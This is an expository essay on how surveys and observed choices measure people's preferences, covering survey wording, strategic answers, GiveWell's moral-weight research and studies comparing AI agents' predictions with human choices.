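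One remedy is a reversed item, a statement of the opposite view, such as "People alive today matter more than people in the distant future". Suppose that 40 people in 100 really think that future people matter as much, 30 think that people today matter more, and 30 will agree with almost anything. The results would be:

- Original statement: 40 + 30 = 70 agree
- Reversed statement: 30 + 30 = 60 agree

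A researcher who used only the original statement would report that 70 percent of people value future generations equally. One who used both statements would find that 70 percent agreed with the first and 60 percent with the second, so at least 30 percent must have agreed with both. These people add the same amount to each result, so subtracting one result from the other removes them and leaves the real difference between the two camps, which is 10 percentage points. The subtraction doesn't reveal what the people who agreed with both think, or whether they have a view at all.

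People who answer carefully may also agree with both statements. A mother might believe that all lives have equal moral worth and also that her own children matter more to her than strangers in the year 3000. She has interpreted "matter" in two ways. Writing a true opposite is difficult, and researchers may have to try many statements before they find a set that measures one attitude.

Another remedy is to make people choose between two statements that each include a drawback. Almost anyone might agree that the government should spend more on law and order. It is better to ask whether the government should do so even if taxes rise, or cut taxes even if that leaves less to spend on law and order. With the drawbacks included, both answers sound reasonable.

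In the survey of the 403, agreement was much lower when the statement mentioned a cost. Average agreement was 6.03 for doing more to help future generations, but only 4.25, just above the midpoint of 4, for paying five percentage points more in tax with none of the money benefiting people alive today. The answers correlated at 0.53, so people who agreed more strongly with the general statement also tended to be more willing to pay. But a government that relied on the general statement would greatly overestimate support for a tax.

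The researcher who ran the survey accepted that agreement might be inflated but thought the order of the statements should still be right, because people who agree more with statement A than with statement B presumably favour A more. This is reasonable when the two statements are equally easy to agree with. But if A sounds noble and B sounds strange, part of the difference in agreement will come from how they sound.

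### Answering a different future

Some people reject the scenario that the asker describes. In the same survey, respondents compared two civilisations that would each last a million years, one with ten billion people in every generation and the other with one billion. The researcher told them that people would be equally happy in both, and that neither would have problems with resources, the environment or overpopulation. The aim was to learn whether respondents thought it good in itself for more happy people to exist.

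Seventy-four people strongly preferred the smaller civilisation. When they explained why, 25 mentioned resources, 22 said it would be less crowded, 10 mentioned overpopulation and 8 mentioned the environment. The question had ruled out nearly all of these reasons. They were comparing two civilisations that they found believable, so their answers show what they expect of a crowded planet but little about the value of additional lives. Another 125 people were indifferent. Some may have thought that extra people made no difference, while others may have thought that a larger population would be better if it did not cause shortages.

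The wording also didn't specify how happy the people were, only that they were equally happy. If a respondent pictures two equally miserable civilisations, she has a good reason to prefer the smaller one even if she would welcome more happy people. And since the world already has about eight billion people, ten billion sounds crowded even to respondents told to assume plentiful resources. Comparing two billion with three billion might make that assumption easier to accept.

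Questions about immortality cause similar trouble. In a recent American online poll, 66 percent of people said they would choose to live forever if they could stay young and perfectly healthy and were free to change their minds. Fourteen percent said no and 20 percent were not sure. Some people who say no to such a question may only be stating a belief that nothing can last forever, which the asker then records as a wish to die.

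Respondents' comments showed that many worried about overpopulation and inequality, so the pollster ran another version that said these problems had been solved. The answers barely changed, and the percentages fit three explanations. The worries may never have been the real reason for people's answers, people may not have believed that anyone could solve the problems, or they may have thought that only they were being offered immortality, which would make overpopulation irrelevant.

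Rewording a question to rule out an objection can even reduce support. The same pollster asked whether the world would be better if everyone could work on whatever they liked and still live well, while robots did the rest. Fifty-one percent said it would be better and 25 percent said worse. He suspected the robots had reminded people of lost jobs, so he rewrote the question so that magic provided everything and nobody lost anything. Support fell to 38 percent and opposition rose to 34. A magical supply of goods may have struck people as a trick. They may also object to a life without necessary work, and neither version addressed that objection.

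An asker can separate beliefs from wishes by first asking whether people think the scenario is possible, then whether they would want it if it were. It also helps to ask for their reasons, as both surveys did for some questions. But some respondents may find it very hard to reason about a world they consider impossible, so their answers to the second question will still be about the world they know.

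*Preferences for the long-term future*, a short research proposal from 2019, suggests giving people detailed portraits of possible futures. People seem to be repelled by descriptions that maximise one thing they value and leave out everything else, and they may find it easier to criticise a full picture than to invent one. Detailed portraits would also leave them fewer gaps to fill. But the asker chooses every added detail, and a respondent who dislikes a portrait may be objecting to an incidental one, such as the architecture.

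According to the proposal, such answers may also not be useful at all. The real future may be so different from anything researchers can describe that present preferences about it are irrelevant. People's intuitions may also suit the world they live in but mislead them about a different one. In the survey of the 403 respondents, answers to many of the statements about a million years from now clustered around "neither agree nor disagree", which suggests many people had no real view.

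These doubts are serious for exact questions, such as how many people should exist in a million years, but weaker for questions about what people would do now. Someone who can't picture the year 3000 can still say whether she would pay more tax this year to store nuclear waste safely for longer, because she knows what the money would otherwise buy. Her answer gives a government some evidence of how much she cares about people she will never meet, though it can't show what those people will want.

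## How do answers depend on who will use them, and for what?

A woman who knows how much tax she would pay to store nuclear waste safely may still have reason to give a survey a different answer. If she expects the government to act on the survey, she can pick the answer that makes the result she wants more likely. In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson warned that people would pretend to want public goods less than they did. Many economists concluded that surveys could not reveal what anyone wanted.

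Richard Carson and Theodore Groves, another economist, thought this went too far. In *Incentive and informational properties of preference questions* (2007), they worked out how a self-interested person would answer various kinds of question. Such a person gives whichever answer serves her best, which is sometimes the truthful one.

### When the truth is the best reply

In their theory, a question is consequential if the respondent thinks the answers may influence a decision and cares how that decision turns out. If either condition fails, every answer leaves her equally well off. An early draft of the theory, printed in the EPA's *Stated Preference* (2000), gives the example of a non-smoker asked about a new low-nicotine cigarette. He may answer truthfully, but economic theory gives no reason to expect him to.

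A question is incentive compatible if answering truthfully is in the respondent's best interest. Suppose a woman would pay at most $40 to have a river cleaned up, and a surveyor asks her, "Would you pay $60 for the clean-up?" The truthful answer is no. Whether that answer is also in her best interest depends on how the results will be used.

Suppose first that the government will clean the river and tax every household $60 if enough people say yes. She would get something worth $40 and pay $60 for it. If her yes raises the chance of this by d, her expected gain from saying yes is

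d × ($40 − $60) = −$20 × d

This is negative however small d is, so she should say no. If the tax were $25, she would gain $15 × d by saying yes, and yes would be her truthful answer. At any price, she does best by telling the truth.

Now suppose a charity will use the survey to decide whether to launch a voluntary fund. Saying yes makes the launch more likely and commits her to nothing. If there is a 50 percent chance that other people will give enough to clean the river, the launch is worth 0.5 × $40 = $20 to her even if she gives nothing, so she should say yes to $60. When the charity comes to collect, she may do best to give nothing and hope that her neighbours pay. Her answer then overstates what the river is worth to her, and her gift understates it. Carson and Groves (2011), in *Incentive and information properties of preference questions*, question why some studies of hypothetical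 bias treat the whole difference between such answers and gifts as a bias in the survey.

Finally, suppose a court will use the answers to decide how much a company must pay for polluting the river, and will spend the money on cleaning it. She pays nothing regardless of her answer, and higher damages mean a cleaner river, so she should say yes to $60. If she can name any amount, she should name the largest one the researchers are likely to believe. A shareholder in the company might do best to say the river is worth nothing to him. In the Exxon Valdez survey, researchers asked about a tax to prevent another spill. People who believed in the plan had a reason to be truthful, but anyone who guessed that the answers were for a lawsuit had a reason to exaggerate.

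The tax question works even if the vote is only advisory, as long as more yes votes make the government more likely to act. A survey of a sample can meet this condition as well as a full referendum can. But the government must be able to make everyone pay, and no other decision should depend on the answer.

The same reasoning applies to things people buy. A shopper who might want a new product should say she would buy it, because that makes it more likely to reach the shops and she can decide later. If the product is already being sold, she should act as if the price puts her off, in the hope that it will be lowered. Market researchers find both patterns. The EPA draft also describes a bar owner who asks his customers whether to replace his only draught beer, a domestic brand at $1, with an imported one at $2. Their answers affect which beer they can buy there, so each customer should name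 the one she would rather have on offer.

### Why a third option causes trouble

Another advantage of a yes-or-no question over most alternatives is that it offers only two options. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved a theorem about groups choosing among three or more options, where any option could win and members may rank them in any order. Under those conditions, any fixed rule for turning members' answers into a choice either lets one person decide everything or sometimes gives someone a reason to misstate her preferences.

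Suppose a town asks 100 residents to pick one of three plans for the river, and will carry out the most popular:

- 45 want to do nothing.
- 40 want a basic clean-up.
- 15 want a full clean-up, but would rather have a basic one than nothing.

If everyone is truthful, the town does nothing. If the 15 who want the full clean-up say they want the basic one, it wins by 55 to 45, and they are better off. The town will then report that nobody wants the full clean-up. If there had been only two plans, none of the 15 would have had a second choice to fall back on.

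The theorem doesn't guarantee that people will be truthful when there are two options, as the voluntary fund shows. It also doesn't predict that they will lie when there are three. If the 15 had no idea how other people would answer, they would do best to name their real favourite. But a researcher who offers three options can't count on truthful answers without knowing how respondents expect each other to answer.

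Asking people to name an amount has the same weakness, because every amount is an option. Carson and Groves predict that if the woman who values the clean-up at $40 expects it to cost her about $60, she will answer zero, since she would rather not have it at that price. A researcher might then conclude that she doesn't care about the river.

A single yes-or-no question reveals little, so a reliable estimate takes a large sample and carefully chosen prices. Carson and Groves therefore do not recommend it for every survey, even though it is the safest format against strategic answers. Asking about a second price would reveal more, but the first price can change people's answers to the second, as in the Exxon Valdez survey.

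### Does belief in consequences change the answer?

In the tax example, the woman's best answer is the same whether her yes raises the chance of the plan by one in ten or one in a million. She loses her reason to be truthful only if her yes doesn't change the chance at all. Surprisingly, some real people do seem to behave this way.

In a 2004 experiment, Carson, Groves and John List varied the probability that a vote on a public good would be binding. The share of people who voted yes was about the same at every probability above zero, but when the vote was hypothetical, the results overestimated what people would pay. Joseph Herriges and his colleagues similarly found that what people said they would pay was about the same however much influence they thought the survey had, unless they thought it had none. The experiment is stronger evidence because the researchers chose the probabilities.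 Beliefs are harder to control, and someone who wants a plan may be more likely to believe that the survey will bring it about.

The closest to a full test took place in Rhode Island, where officials used a survey about a water supply issue to help make policy and residents later voted on the issue in a binding referendum. At a cost of $250, 48 percent said yes in the survey and 46 percent in the referendum, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is good evidence for surveys of that kind, but it comes from one vote on something people use every day.

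Researchers have also tried to reduce exaggeration by warning people about it. A typical script, which economists call "cheap talk", tells respondents that more people say yes in surveys than would really pay. In 2005 Erwin Bulte and his colleagues found that this script produced about the same estimates as stressing that the survey had consequences, while a version of the survey that seemed very hypothetical produced higher ones. Carson and Groves dislike the warning because it may make a respondent suspect that something is wrong with the plan or that her neighbours won't pay their share, and because researchers tend to count any fall in the stated amounts as a success.

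People may not notice when a truthful answer is in their own interest. Some experimenters test this by giving each participant a private cash value for an imaginary good, such as $40, so that the experimenters know what a truthful answer would be. In one such experiment, from 2003, only about half of the participants answered truthfully, while 41 percent understated their value and 12 percent overstated it. Laura Taylor and her colleagues found frequent mistakes even in a yes-or-no vote with real payment, though the overall result was about what truthful voting would have produced. Mistakes that cancel out may not matter to an economist who wants a total, but individual mistakes are a much bigger problem for a doctor who wants to know what one patient prefers.

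Zawojska and Czajkowski (2015), in *Re-examining empirical evidence on contingent valuation*, reviewed earlier tests of the method and concluded that, after accounting for incentives, the evidence consistently supports it. This conclusion is too generous unless researchers decide in advance which surveys meet the incentive conditions. Otherwise a defender can count every success as support and blame every failure on a missing condition. Zawojska and Czajkowski also acknowledge that many surveys do not meet these conditions.

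A good incentive encourages a person to report what she thinks, but it doesn't help her work out what that is. Students reversed their preferences between gambles even when stating an honest price was in their interest, so incentives can't explain all the differences in answers to different forms of question. Carson and Groves accept that psychologists' criticisms may apply to surveys, but argue that if so, they also apply to people's behaviour in markets.

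### Consumer or citizen, patient or payer

Honest answers can also differ because people want different things as consumers and as citizens, as the philosopher Mark Sagoff argued in the 1980s. As consumers, they think about what they would like for themselves, while as citizens they judge what their community ought to do. Sagoff described asking his students about a plan for a ski resort in Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Many would have enjoyed visiting the resort, but nearly all thought it was wrong to build it. He objected to economists who treat such a judgement as one more thing people would pay for.

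Sagoff's distinction between consumers and citizens is not always sharp, because citizens also have to decide what their community can afford. But mixing the two roles can distort the total when answers are added up. Suppose two neighbours would each pay $30 for their own enjoyment of a cleaner river and $10 more for the other's enjoyment. The total is $60 if both answer only for themselves and $80 if both include their concern for each other. The extra $20 is for benefits already counted in each neighbour's own $30. Pleasure in a neighbour's good fortune is arguably a benefit too, but a woman who cares about her neighbour should also mind the neighbour's tax bill, which the extra $10 leaves out.

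In health care, the person who needs a treatment may not be the one who pays for it. Tsuchiya and Watson (2017), in *Re-thinking "the different perspectives that can be used when eliciting preferences in health"*, distinguish the user of a treatment, the payer, and the assessor who judges its value. The respondent is always the assessor but may or may not have the other roles, which gives five kinds of preference.

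| Kind of preference | Who is ill | Who pays | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | The respondent | The respondent | What would you pay to be cured? |
| Non-use | Other people | The respondent | What would you pay to cure strangers of an illness you will never have? |
| Proxy | Other people | Those people | What do you think the patients would pay? |
| Social | Other people | Everyone | If you were the official in charge, how much should each citizen pay to treat them? |
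| Socially inclusive personal | The respondent and others | Everyone | How much should each citizen pay for a treatment that you and others need? |

Timing also matters. The statement that 5 percent of a town's 1,000 people will fall ill could mean four things. It could mean that 50 already identified people will fall ill, that 50 people nobody can yet identify will fall ill, that each person separately faces a 5 percent chance, so the total will be around 50, or that there is a 5 percent chance that all 1,000 will fall ill together. The expected number is 50 in all four cases, but someone who dislikes unequal outcomes may object most to those where only a few people suffer, and someone who fears disasters may object most to the last. Combining the five kinds of preference with these four cases and with illness that has already begun gives 25 perspectives, two of which are impossible. Tsuchiya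 and Watson did not measure how much answers differ among the remaining 23, but an asker who leaves the role and timing vague won't know which perspective each respondent had in mind.

### Lives against income

GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, has to compare programmes that save children from malaria with programmes that give cash to poor households. It does this with "moral weights", which represent how much one outcome is worth relative to another. For years the weights came from its own staff. According to GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019), very few researchers had asked people in low-income countries how they would make these trade-offs. So GiveWell paid the research organisation IDinsight to ask them.

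IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences* describes interviews in 2019 with more than 1,800 people on low incomes in four regions of Ghana and Kenya, who answered in two roles. As individuals, they said what they would pay to reduce the risk of death for themselves and their children. Then they imagined deciding for their community, and chose between programmes that saved people of different ages, and between saving lives and giving out cash.

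Researchers can calculate the value of preventing a death from the small amounts people would pay to reduce their own risk of dying. If 2,000 people would each pay $20 to lower their risk by 1 in 2,000, they would together pay $40,000 to prevent one death on average. IDinsight's central estimate was $40,721 for people aged five and over and $65,906 for younger children. These were 1.7 and 4.9 times the medians among GiveWell's staff, which implies staff values of about $24,000 and $13,500. So respondents valued saving lives more highly than the staff did and, unlike the staff, placed a higher value on saving young children than on saving older people.

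About 38 percent of respondents chose to save children's lives over any amount of cash offered, up to $10 million. Some told interviewers that no sum could justify giving up the chance to save a life, and many said anyone might go on to achieve great things.

The result depends heavily on how the researcher treats these answers. Suppose two people would switch to the cash programme at $30,000 and $50,000, and a third still refuses at $10 million. If the researcher leaves out the third person, the mean is $40,000. If he counts her at $10 million, the mean is $3.36 million, which is a minimum because she refused that amount. With her included, the median is $50,000, however much more than $10 million she would require.

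GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots* (2025) gives two reasons to doubt people's answers. Those with little schooling may find it hard to think about small probabilities, which mainly affects the questions about risk. Some may have refused to choose cash because they felt it would make them look callous, but they may also have meant what they said.

GiveWell changed its weights after the survey. Its median staff member had valued saving a child under five at 50 times as much as doubling one person's consumption for a year, and GiveWell raised this to 100 times. It also began to count the deaths of young children and of older people equally. But GiveWell (2020) explained that it did not trust the survey enough to rely on it, because the questions were complicated and some samples were small. Respondents also appeared to value seven- and eight-year-olds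 far more than children of six or nine, which nobody could explain.

To compare deaths at different ages, GiveWell therefore surveyed about 70 of its largest donors and gave their answers 60 percent of the weight. Another 10 percent went to one staff member's earlier figures. The last 30 percent went to the years of life lost at each age, partly as a stand-in for the answers from Ghana and Kenya. GiveWell kept the average value of a life at 100, so the survey still influenced the choice between lives and income.

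GiveWell also wrote that the refusals did not help allocate resources. But someone who always puts lives first is giving a usable instruction, which is to fund cash transfers only when there are no more lives to save. GiveWell anticipated this view and wrote that, if it were right, governments in poorer countries should be acting very differently. That is a reason to hesitate, but what governments do is weak evidence of what poor people in Ghana want.

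In 2025 IDinsight tried again in Kenya and India, using several methods to get more considered and honest answers. Interviewers asked people to explain the task back to them, gave them time to think and warned them about exaggeration. Some versions asked what other people would choose. Others used a scoring method that rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted. According to *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods*, none of this made preferences more consistent than in 2019. About a quarter of the Kenyan sample still said that no number of cash transfers would persuade them to let one more child die. When the choice was between cash and access to family planning for a young woman, nearly everyone refused to trade.

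These were pilots, and GiveWell had planned for only 100 people in each country. Still, if most of the refusals in 2019 had been careless or polite, the new methods should have removed more of them.

### When the asker has a stake

GiveWell published answers that differed from its own staff's views. Someone with money at risk may be less willing to do that. Both sides in the Exxon Valdez case paid for research, and each got results that helped it. This can happen without anyone cheating, because economists who expect a method to fail look for tests it is likely to fail, while those who expect it to work take great care over the questionnaire. The choice of analysis alone can more than double the estimated total, so a lawyer can hire an expert who prefers the analysis that helps their side.

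Poll sponsors can also choose what to publish. Suppose a developer tries five wordings of a question about a new stadium on five groups of residents, and finds 38, 44, 49, 53 and 61 percent in favour. It announces only that 61 percent support the stadium. Every respondent was honest and the wording may look fair, so a reader who sees only that poll can't tell that the average across the five was 49 percent.

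Respondents may also react to the sponsor. A resident who knows that the developer is asking might say no, hoping to get a smaller stadium, or say yes to avoid offending a polite interviewer. The size of this effect varies. The patients with Parkinson's disease gave similar answers whoever they thought was calling, but they had little reason to impress anyone.

Social desirability bias is people's tendency to give answers that make them look good. It differs from the strategic behaviour that Carson and Groves describe, because the respondent is trying to influence what the interviewer thinks of her, not what the government does. Making a question consequential may not be enough to prevent it. If the woman who values the river at $40 has a one-in-a-million chance of tipping the decision on the $60 tax, a false yes costs her an expected 0.000001 × $20, or a five-hundredth of a cent. Even slight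 embarrassment about seeming mean could outweigh that. In Carson and Groves's theory, only the direction of the incentive matters, but its size also matters if the respondent has another motive to answer differently.

Asking what other people would choose is one way to avoid the embarrassment, because a respondent can say that her neighbours would take the cash without seeming callous herself. But this replaces her own preference with what Tsuchiya and Watson call a proxy. She may be wrong about her neighbours, or describe them as more selfish than they are.

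### Predicting, helping and giving people a say

Even if people answer honestly and nobody has an interest in the result, the answers may be good for one purpose and poor for another. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) shows this with ratings of AI chatbots. It uses data on 1,396 people who first rated how important various qualities were in a chatbot's replies, such as being factual, creative or safe. They then held several conversations, and at the start of each, up to four chatbots answered the same message and the participant scored every reply out of 100.

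Reply length was the strongest influence the researchers found, though the questionnaire had not mentioned it. Longer replies scored higher, by about 5.6 points for each standard deviation of length. To test the stated priorities, the researchers measured each quality from the text, for example by counting numbers and names as a sign of factual content. On average, people who gave a quality higher priority did not give higher scores to replies that had more of it by these measures.

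The researchers also measured the qualities using other participants' impressions of each chatbot. People who gave a quality higher priority did tend to prefer the chatbots that others thought were strong on it. So people may know what they want, and the text measures may have been poor, since counting names and numbers is a crude test of whether a reply is factual. The impressions are imperfect too, because chatbots that did well on one quality usually did well on all of them, but the result held when the researchers removed this general impression of quality.

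More specific comments were more informative about length. Participants who had asked for shorter replies in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. The method used to find these requests missed most of them, so the result is evidence of a link but not a good measure of its size.

These stated priorities are of almost no use to a company that wants to predict which reply a particular person will prefer. A simple model with no information about the individual ordered 65.8 percent of pairs of replies correctly, and adding the person's priorities did not detectably improve its accuracy. The most useful personal information was written feedback from the person's other conversations, which added 0.13 percentage points, or about one more correct pair in every 770, while improving the general model added 1.11 points. Most people had only about six conversations, so a longer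 record might help more. The right test for this use is to check predictions against choices not used to fit the model, as Chen and colleagues did.

A company that wants to help its users needs a different test. Participants tended to see longer replies as more factual, whether or not they were. Suppose a man says he wants facts but gives his highest scores to long replies. The company could predict that longer replies would get higher scores from him, but to find out whether they are good for him, it would have to check whether he ends up knowing more. His scores can't show that. Similarly, a survey could correctly predict that students would move to California for the weather without showing that they would be happier there.

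Decision makers may also ask people what they want because those affected by a decision should have a say in it. The answers then don't need to predict later choices. A referendum on a river tax is binding even if some voters change their minds a month later. The process should be judged by whether the people affected could take part, understood the question and answered it in the right role, and whether the decision maker considered unwelcome answers. The people in the chatbot study came from an online workforce, so even a perfect forecast of their ratings would not have given everyone else a say.

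IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* suggests that surveying poor people might make GiveWell one of the most democratic private foundations in the world. That claim is about having a say, and GiveWell's use of the answers only partly supports it. GiveWell gave more weight to the answers of 70 large donors than to those of 1,800 people surveyed in Ghana and Kenya, because it found the donors' answers more plausible and more detailed, and because it wanted donors to know what they were paying for. The strange values for seven- and eight-year-olds were a good reason to doubt that the survey had measured what would help people most, but they did not justify giving the donors more say.

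## Is it safer to watch what people choose?

GiveWell asked people in Ghana and Kenya how they would weigh lives against cash. An economist might have preferred to see how much the same people spend on mosquito nets. Whitehead (2024) writes in *Review of Contingent Valuation of Environmental Goods* that most economists prefer to infer values from people's choices, an approach called revealed preference, and commonly believe that it gives unbiased estimates of what places and services are worth to the people who use them.

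The main argument for watching choices is that people have to give something up when they choose. A woman can say she loves peace and quiet without sacrificing anything, but if she pays $150 a month more to live on a quiet street, she gives up whatever else the money would have bought. Choosing also makes people weigh one aim against another. Patients can rate both long life and comfort ten out of ten, but a patient who has to accept or refuse a painful treatment must put one of them first. Watching choices also requires no questions, so people can't be swayed by how a question is worded.

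But an economist can infer what she values from her choice only by assuming that she chose well. Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, describe the traditional approach as observing people's choices while assuming that they are completely rational. If the woman viewed the flat on a Sunday and didn't know about the weekday lorries, her rent shows what she would pay for quiet but not that she got it.

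### The same job for opposite reasons

Suppose that roofing pays $2,000 a year more than similar work on the ground, and adds 1 in 5,000 to a worker's risk of dying that year. Two men take the job:

- Adam knows the risk. He cares more about the money than about the danger, and would have accepted an extra $1,000.
- Ben is cautious, and would want $6,000 to run a risk of 1 in 5,000. But he thinks roofing adds only 1 in 50,000, and he would run a risk that small for $600.

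An economist who knows the true risk will conclude that both men would accept it for $2,000 or less. Using the same method as IDinsight, they will infer that neither man values preventing a death at more than $2,000 × 5,000 = $10 million. That is right for Adam, whose figure is $5 million, but Ben's is $30 million, and he would turn the job down if he knew the risk. A third man might know the risk and value his safety as much as Ben does, but take the job because nobody else will hire him.

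Actual wages are even harder to interpret. Chandra and colleagues (2025) note in *Living Large or Long* that economists usually estimate what people would give up for another year of life from the extra pay workers get for accepting very small risks of death. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) object in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* that dangerous jobs differ from safe ones in ways researchers can't see, that the people who take them are not typical, and that people are bad at judging small risks. Habit and weak self-control also make choices misleading. A man who thinks life is priceless may still not spend two seconds fastening his seat belt, and taking that choice at face value would understate how much he values his life.

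For many outcomes there is no choice to observe. Whitehead gives the examples of a fishing site that does not exist yet and a place that people value but never visit. Some public policy questions are even further from anything people choose. For example, people do not get to trade years in poverty for years of life at a stated rate, so *Shorter or poorer attitudes toward trade between poverty and mortality* asked 20,000 people in seven countries to weigh one against the other. By both the mean and the median, they would spend no more than about two years in poverty to gain one more year of life.

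### Thirteen choices or a set of instructions

Researchers can directly compare people's choices with their explanations when people can give both. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) asked 267 American adults to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs with money prizes. Each person then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries for them. They could look back at their choices while writing, and had to spend at least a minute on the page.

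The researchers created two agents for each person from the same AI model, Claude Opus 4.5. One saw the person's 13 choices and the other saw only the instructions. The person and both agents then chose from 13 new pairs. Any of these decisions could determine the person's bonus, which gave people a reason to choose carefully and write useful instructions. The table shows how often an agent made the same choice as the person.

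| What the agent had | Later choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's own instructions | 71% |
| Instructions an AI wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |

The gap between 71 and 74 percent is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it amounts to less than half a choice in 13. A standard economic model of risk-taking, fitted to the same 13 choices, predicted 75 percent, so the agent probably missed little of the useful information in the choices.

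With just two choices from harder pairs, the agent did about as well as the agent with the instructions. It reached 68 percent when the two choices came from easy pairs, in which one lottery was clearly better or worth far more on average. Easy choices reveal little, presumably because most people make them the same way.

Ellis and Huang attribute most of the gap to people's difficulty in putting their preferences into words. The AI's instructions did about as well as the choices themselves, which shows that words can convey the information. They were also much longer than the instructions people wrote, averaging 1,546 characters compared with 239, and mentioned expected value more often. But the AI based its instructions on the 13 choices, so they were choice data in another form, and the result doesn't show that people could have written them by trying harder. When GPT-5.4 did both the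 writing and the predicting, its instructions scored only 71 percent.

Results varied widely between people. The agent with the choices did better for 46 percent of them, the agent with the instructions for 28 percent, and the two tied for the rest. Choices had the largest advantage for people who often broke a standard rule of consistency. For example, someone might prefer a certain $30 to an 80 percent chance of $40, but prefer a 20 percent chance of $40 to a 25 percent chance of $30. The second pair is the first with each chance of winning divided by four, so under the standard theory their preference should not switch. For people who never switched, the two agents did about equally well. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who do switch have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe.

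People also had to choose which agent would act for them. Excluding ties, 56 percent picked the one that predicted them better, which is not significantly more than the 50 percent expected by chance. Most people picked the agent they believed would do at least as well as the other, so the problem was that they misjudged the agents. This matters for anyone who plans to let users choose between describing what they want and demonstrating it.

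The test scores agents by how well they match people's later choices, which favours the agent that saw their earlier ones. Suppose a man writes, "Always take the bet with the higher average payment", but can't resist a big prize when he sees one. An agent that copies his habit will match more of his later choices than one that follows his instruction. If he considers the habit a weakness, the agent that follows his instruction serves him better but still scores lower. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when their words and choices differ, for instance because of temptation.

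When a person's choices and instructions conflict, someone still has to decide which to follow. The researchers also gave agents both and looked at the decisions where the two pointed to different lotteries. Claude followed the instructions 67 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 49 percent. The same person could therefore get different decisions from the two models without having said which evidence should count for more.

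### Choosing between whole lives

Abdel Haq and colleagues conclude that neither what people say nor what they do is automatically the better guide to how they value things like a long life or pleasant work. For example, people may say that relationships matter more to them than income and still take the better-paid job over the more fulfilling one. The researchers therefore asked people to make a choice that nobody can make in real life.

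In the spring of 2025, 2,907 Americans read pairs of invented life stories and said which life they would prefer for themselves. Each story was a few paragraphs long and covered a whole life, including work, family, income and death. One example in the paper, which respondents did not see, describes a folk musician who toured with her brothers, collected cowboy boots and never married. The researchers wrote 28 basic stories and randomly varied some details, such as age at death (from 60 to 90) and income (up to a third higher or lower). Some stories also mentioned hardship at work.

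This design avoids several problems with wages. Readers do not have to judge tiny risks or resist temptation, and because the researchers assigned the incomes at random, a higher income does not come with a different kind of job. But the answers are still stated preferences. A reader gives up nothing herself by choosing the longer life, and she may judge that life by how well it reads as a story.

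The survey also shows how noisy such choices are. About 2,000 people saw one pair again four weeks later, and they chose the same story 74 percent of the time. Two different people who saw the same pair agreed 61 percent of the time. To interpret this, the researchers assume that a person sometimes follows a fixed preference and otherwise answers at random. If she follows her preference 70 percent of the time, she will do so on both occasions in 49 percent of cases. In the other 51 percent, her answers will match half of the time by luck:

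0.70 × 0.70 + 0.51 ÷ 2 = 0.745

So people behaved as if they answered at random about 30 percent of the time. After removing this noise, the researchers estimate that in an average pair, 80 percent of people prefer one life and 20 percent prefer the other. The calculation assumes that nobody changed their mind during the four weeks and that everyone had a preference at the start. But the figures would look much the same if some people had formed a view only while reading, as with Converse's voters.

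Random answers make people seem less sensitive to everything, but they need not distort the trade-off between two things. Suppose that, among careful readers, 10 percent more years of life raises the chance of choosing a story by 10 percentage points, and 10 percent more income raises it by 2 points, so longevity counts five times as much as income. If people answer at random 30 percent of the time, the effects shrink to 7 points and 1.4 points, but the ratio is still five. This is why the researchers value each feature of a life by dividing its effect by the effect of income.

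The paper's main question was whether GPT-5.4 would make the same trade-offs as people. The researchers gave it the same pairs before publishing the human results, so it could not have learned the answers from them. Its choices predicted a person's choice better than another person's choices did, partly because it answered less randomly. When it answered without reasoning first, then relative to income, it valued longevity about 44 percent more than people did and avoiding hardship at work about 32 percent less. Both differences could be due to chance. When it reasoned first, it predicted people's choices better but valued longevity more than twice as much as they did.

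This agreement is weaker support for the survey than it may seem. The model learned from human writing, so if people overrate lives that make good stories, the model may do the same. Abdel Haq and colleagues accept that they can't yet tell whether the model reproduces people's preferences or their biases. Its answers also reflect the typical American rather than any particular one. Giving it a person's age, family situation and attitudes to things like work and risk did not meaningfully improve its answers.

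### Choosing an outcome or being given it

Even an informed choice with real consequences can mislead a government that wants to know how a policy would affect people. Comerford and Lades (2021), in *Responsibility utility and the difference between preference and desirance*, illustrate this with an old joke. A grandmother and a stranger on a train order cake, and the stranger grabs the larger slice. She tells him that this is rude and that she would have offered him that slice. He replies that he would have accepted, so she has got what she wanted.

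She has the smaller slice either way, but he has taken away her chance to be generous. Comerford and Lades use the name responsibility utility for the good or bad feeling of being responsible for an outcome. Choiceless utility is what the same outcome would be worth to her if it simply happened to her. When she chooses, both count:

value of a chosen outcome = choiceless utility + responsibility utility

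Suppose a woman values a large slice of cake at 10 and a small one at 7, but taking the large one would make her feel greedy, which would reduce its value to 6. She will choose the small slice, because 7 is more than 6. If a waiter served the cake, she would rather he gave her the large one, because 10 is more than 7. Comerford and Lades call her ranking when she chooses for herself a preference, and they invented the word "desirance" for her ranking when the waiter serves.

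Fear of regret can also make people's choices differ from their preferences over outcomes. In one experiment, people were offered a free pen to swap their lottery ticket for another that was just as likely to win. Over a third refused. They would have been better off if they had simply been given the second ticket and the pen, but a person who swaps has to live with the thought that she might have given away the winning ticket.

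Comerford and Lades tested the idea on 100 online workers, who each received 35 cents for a survey. They asked respondents whether they would be more satisfied if another worker got 35 cents or 50 cents. Fifty-three percent said 50 cents when a random process would decide the amount, compared with 73 percent when the respondents would decide it themselves. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for how responsible people felt and how much better they would feel about paying the larger sum.

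The experiment was small, and only 15 cents of somebody else's money was at stake. People in the random group felt fairly responsible for the payment (2.2 on a scale from 0 to 4), although they had just read that they had no control over it. The questions about responsibility came straight after the main one, so people may have answered them to be consistent with their first answer. The result makes the effect plausible but doesn't show how large it is when more is at stake.

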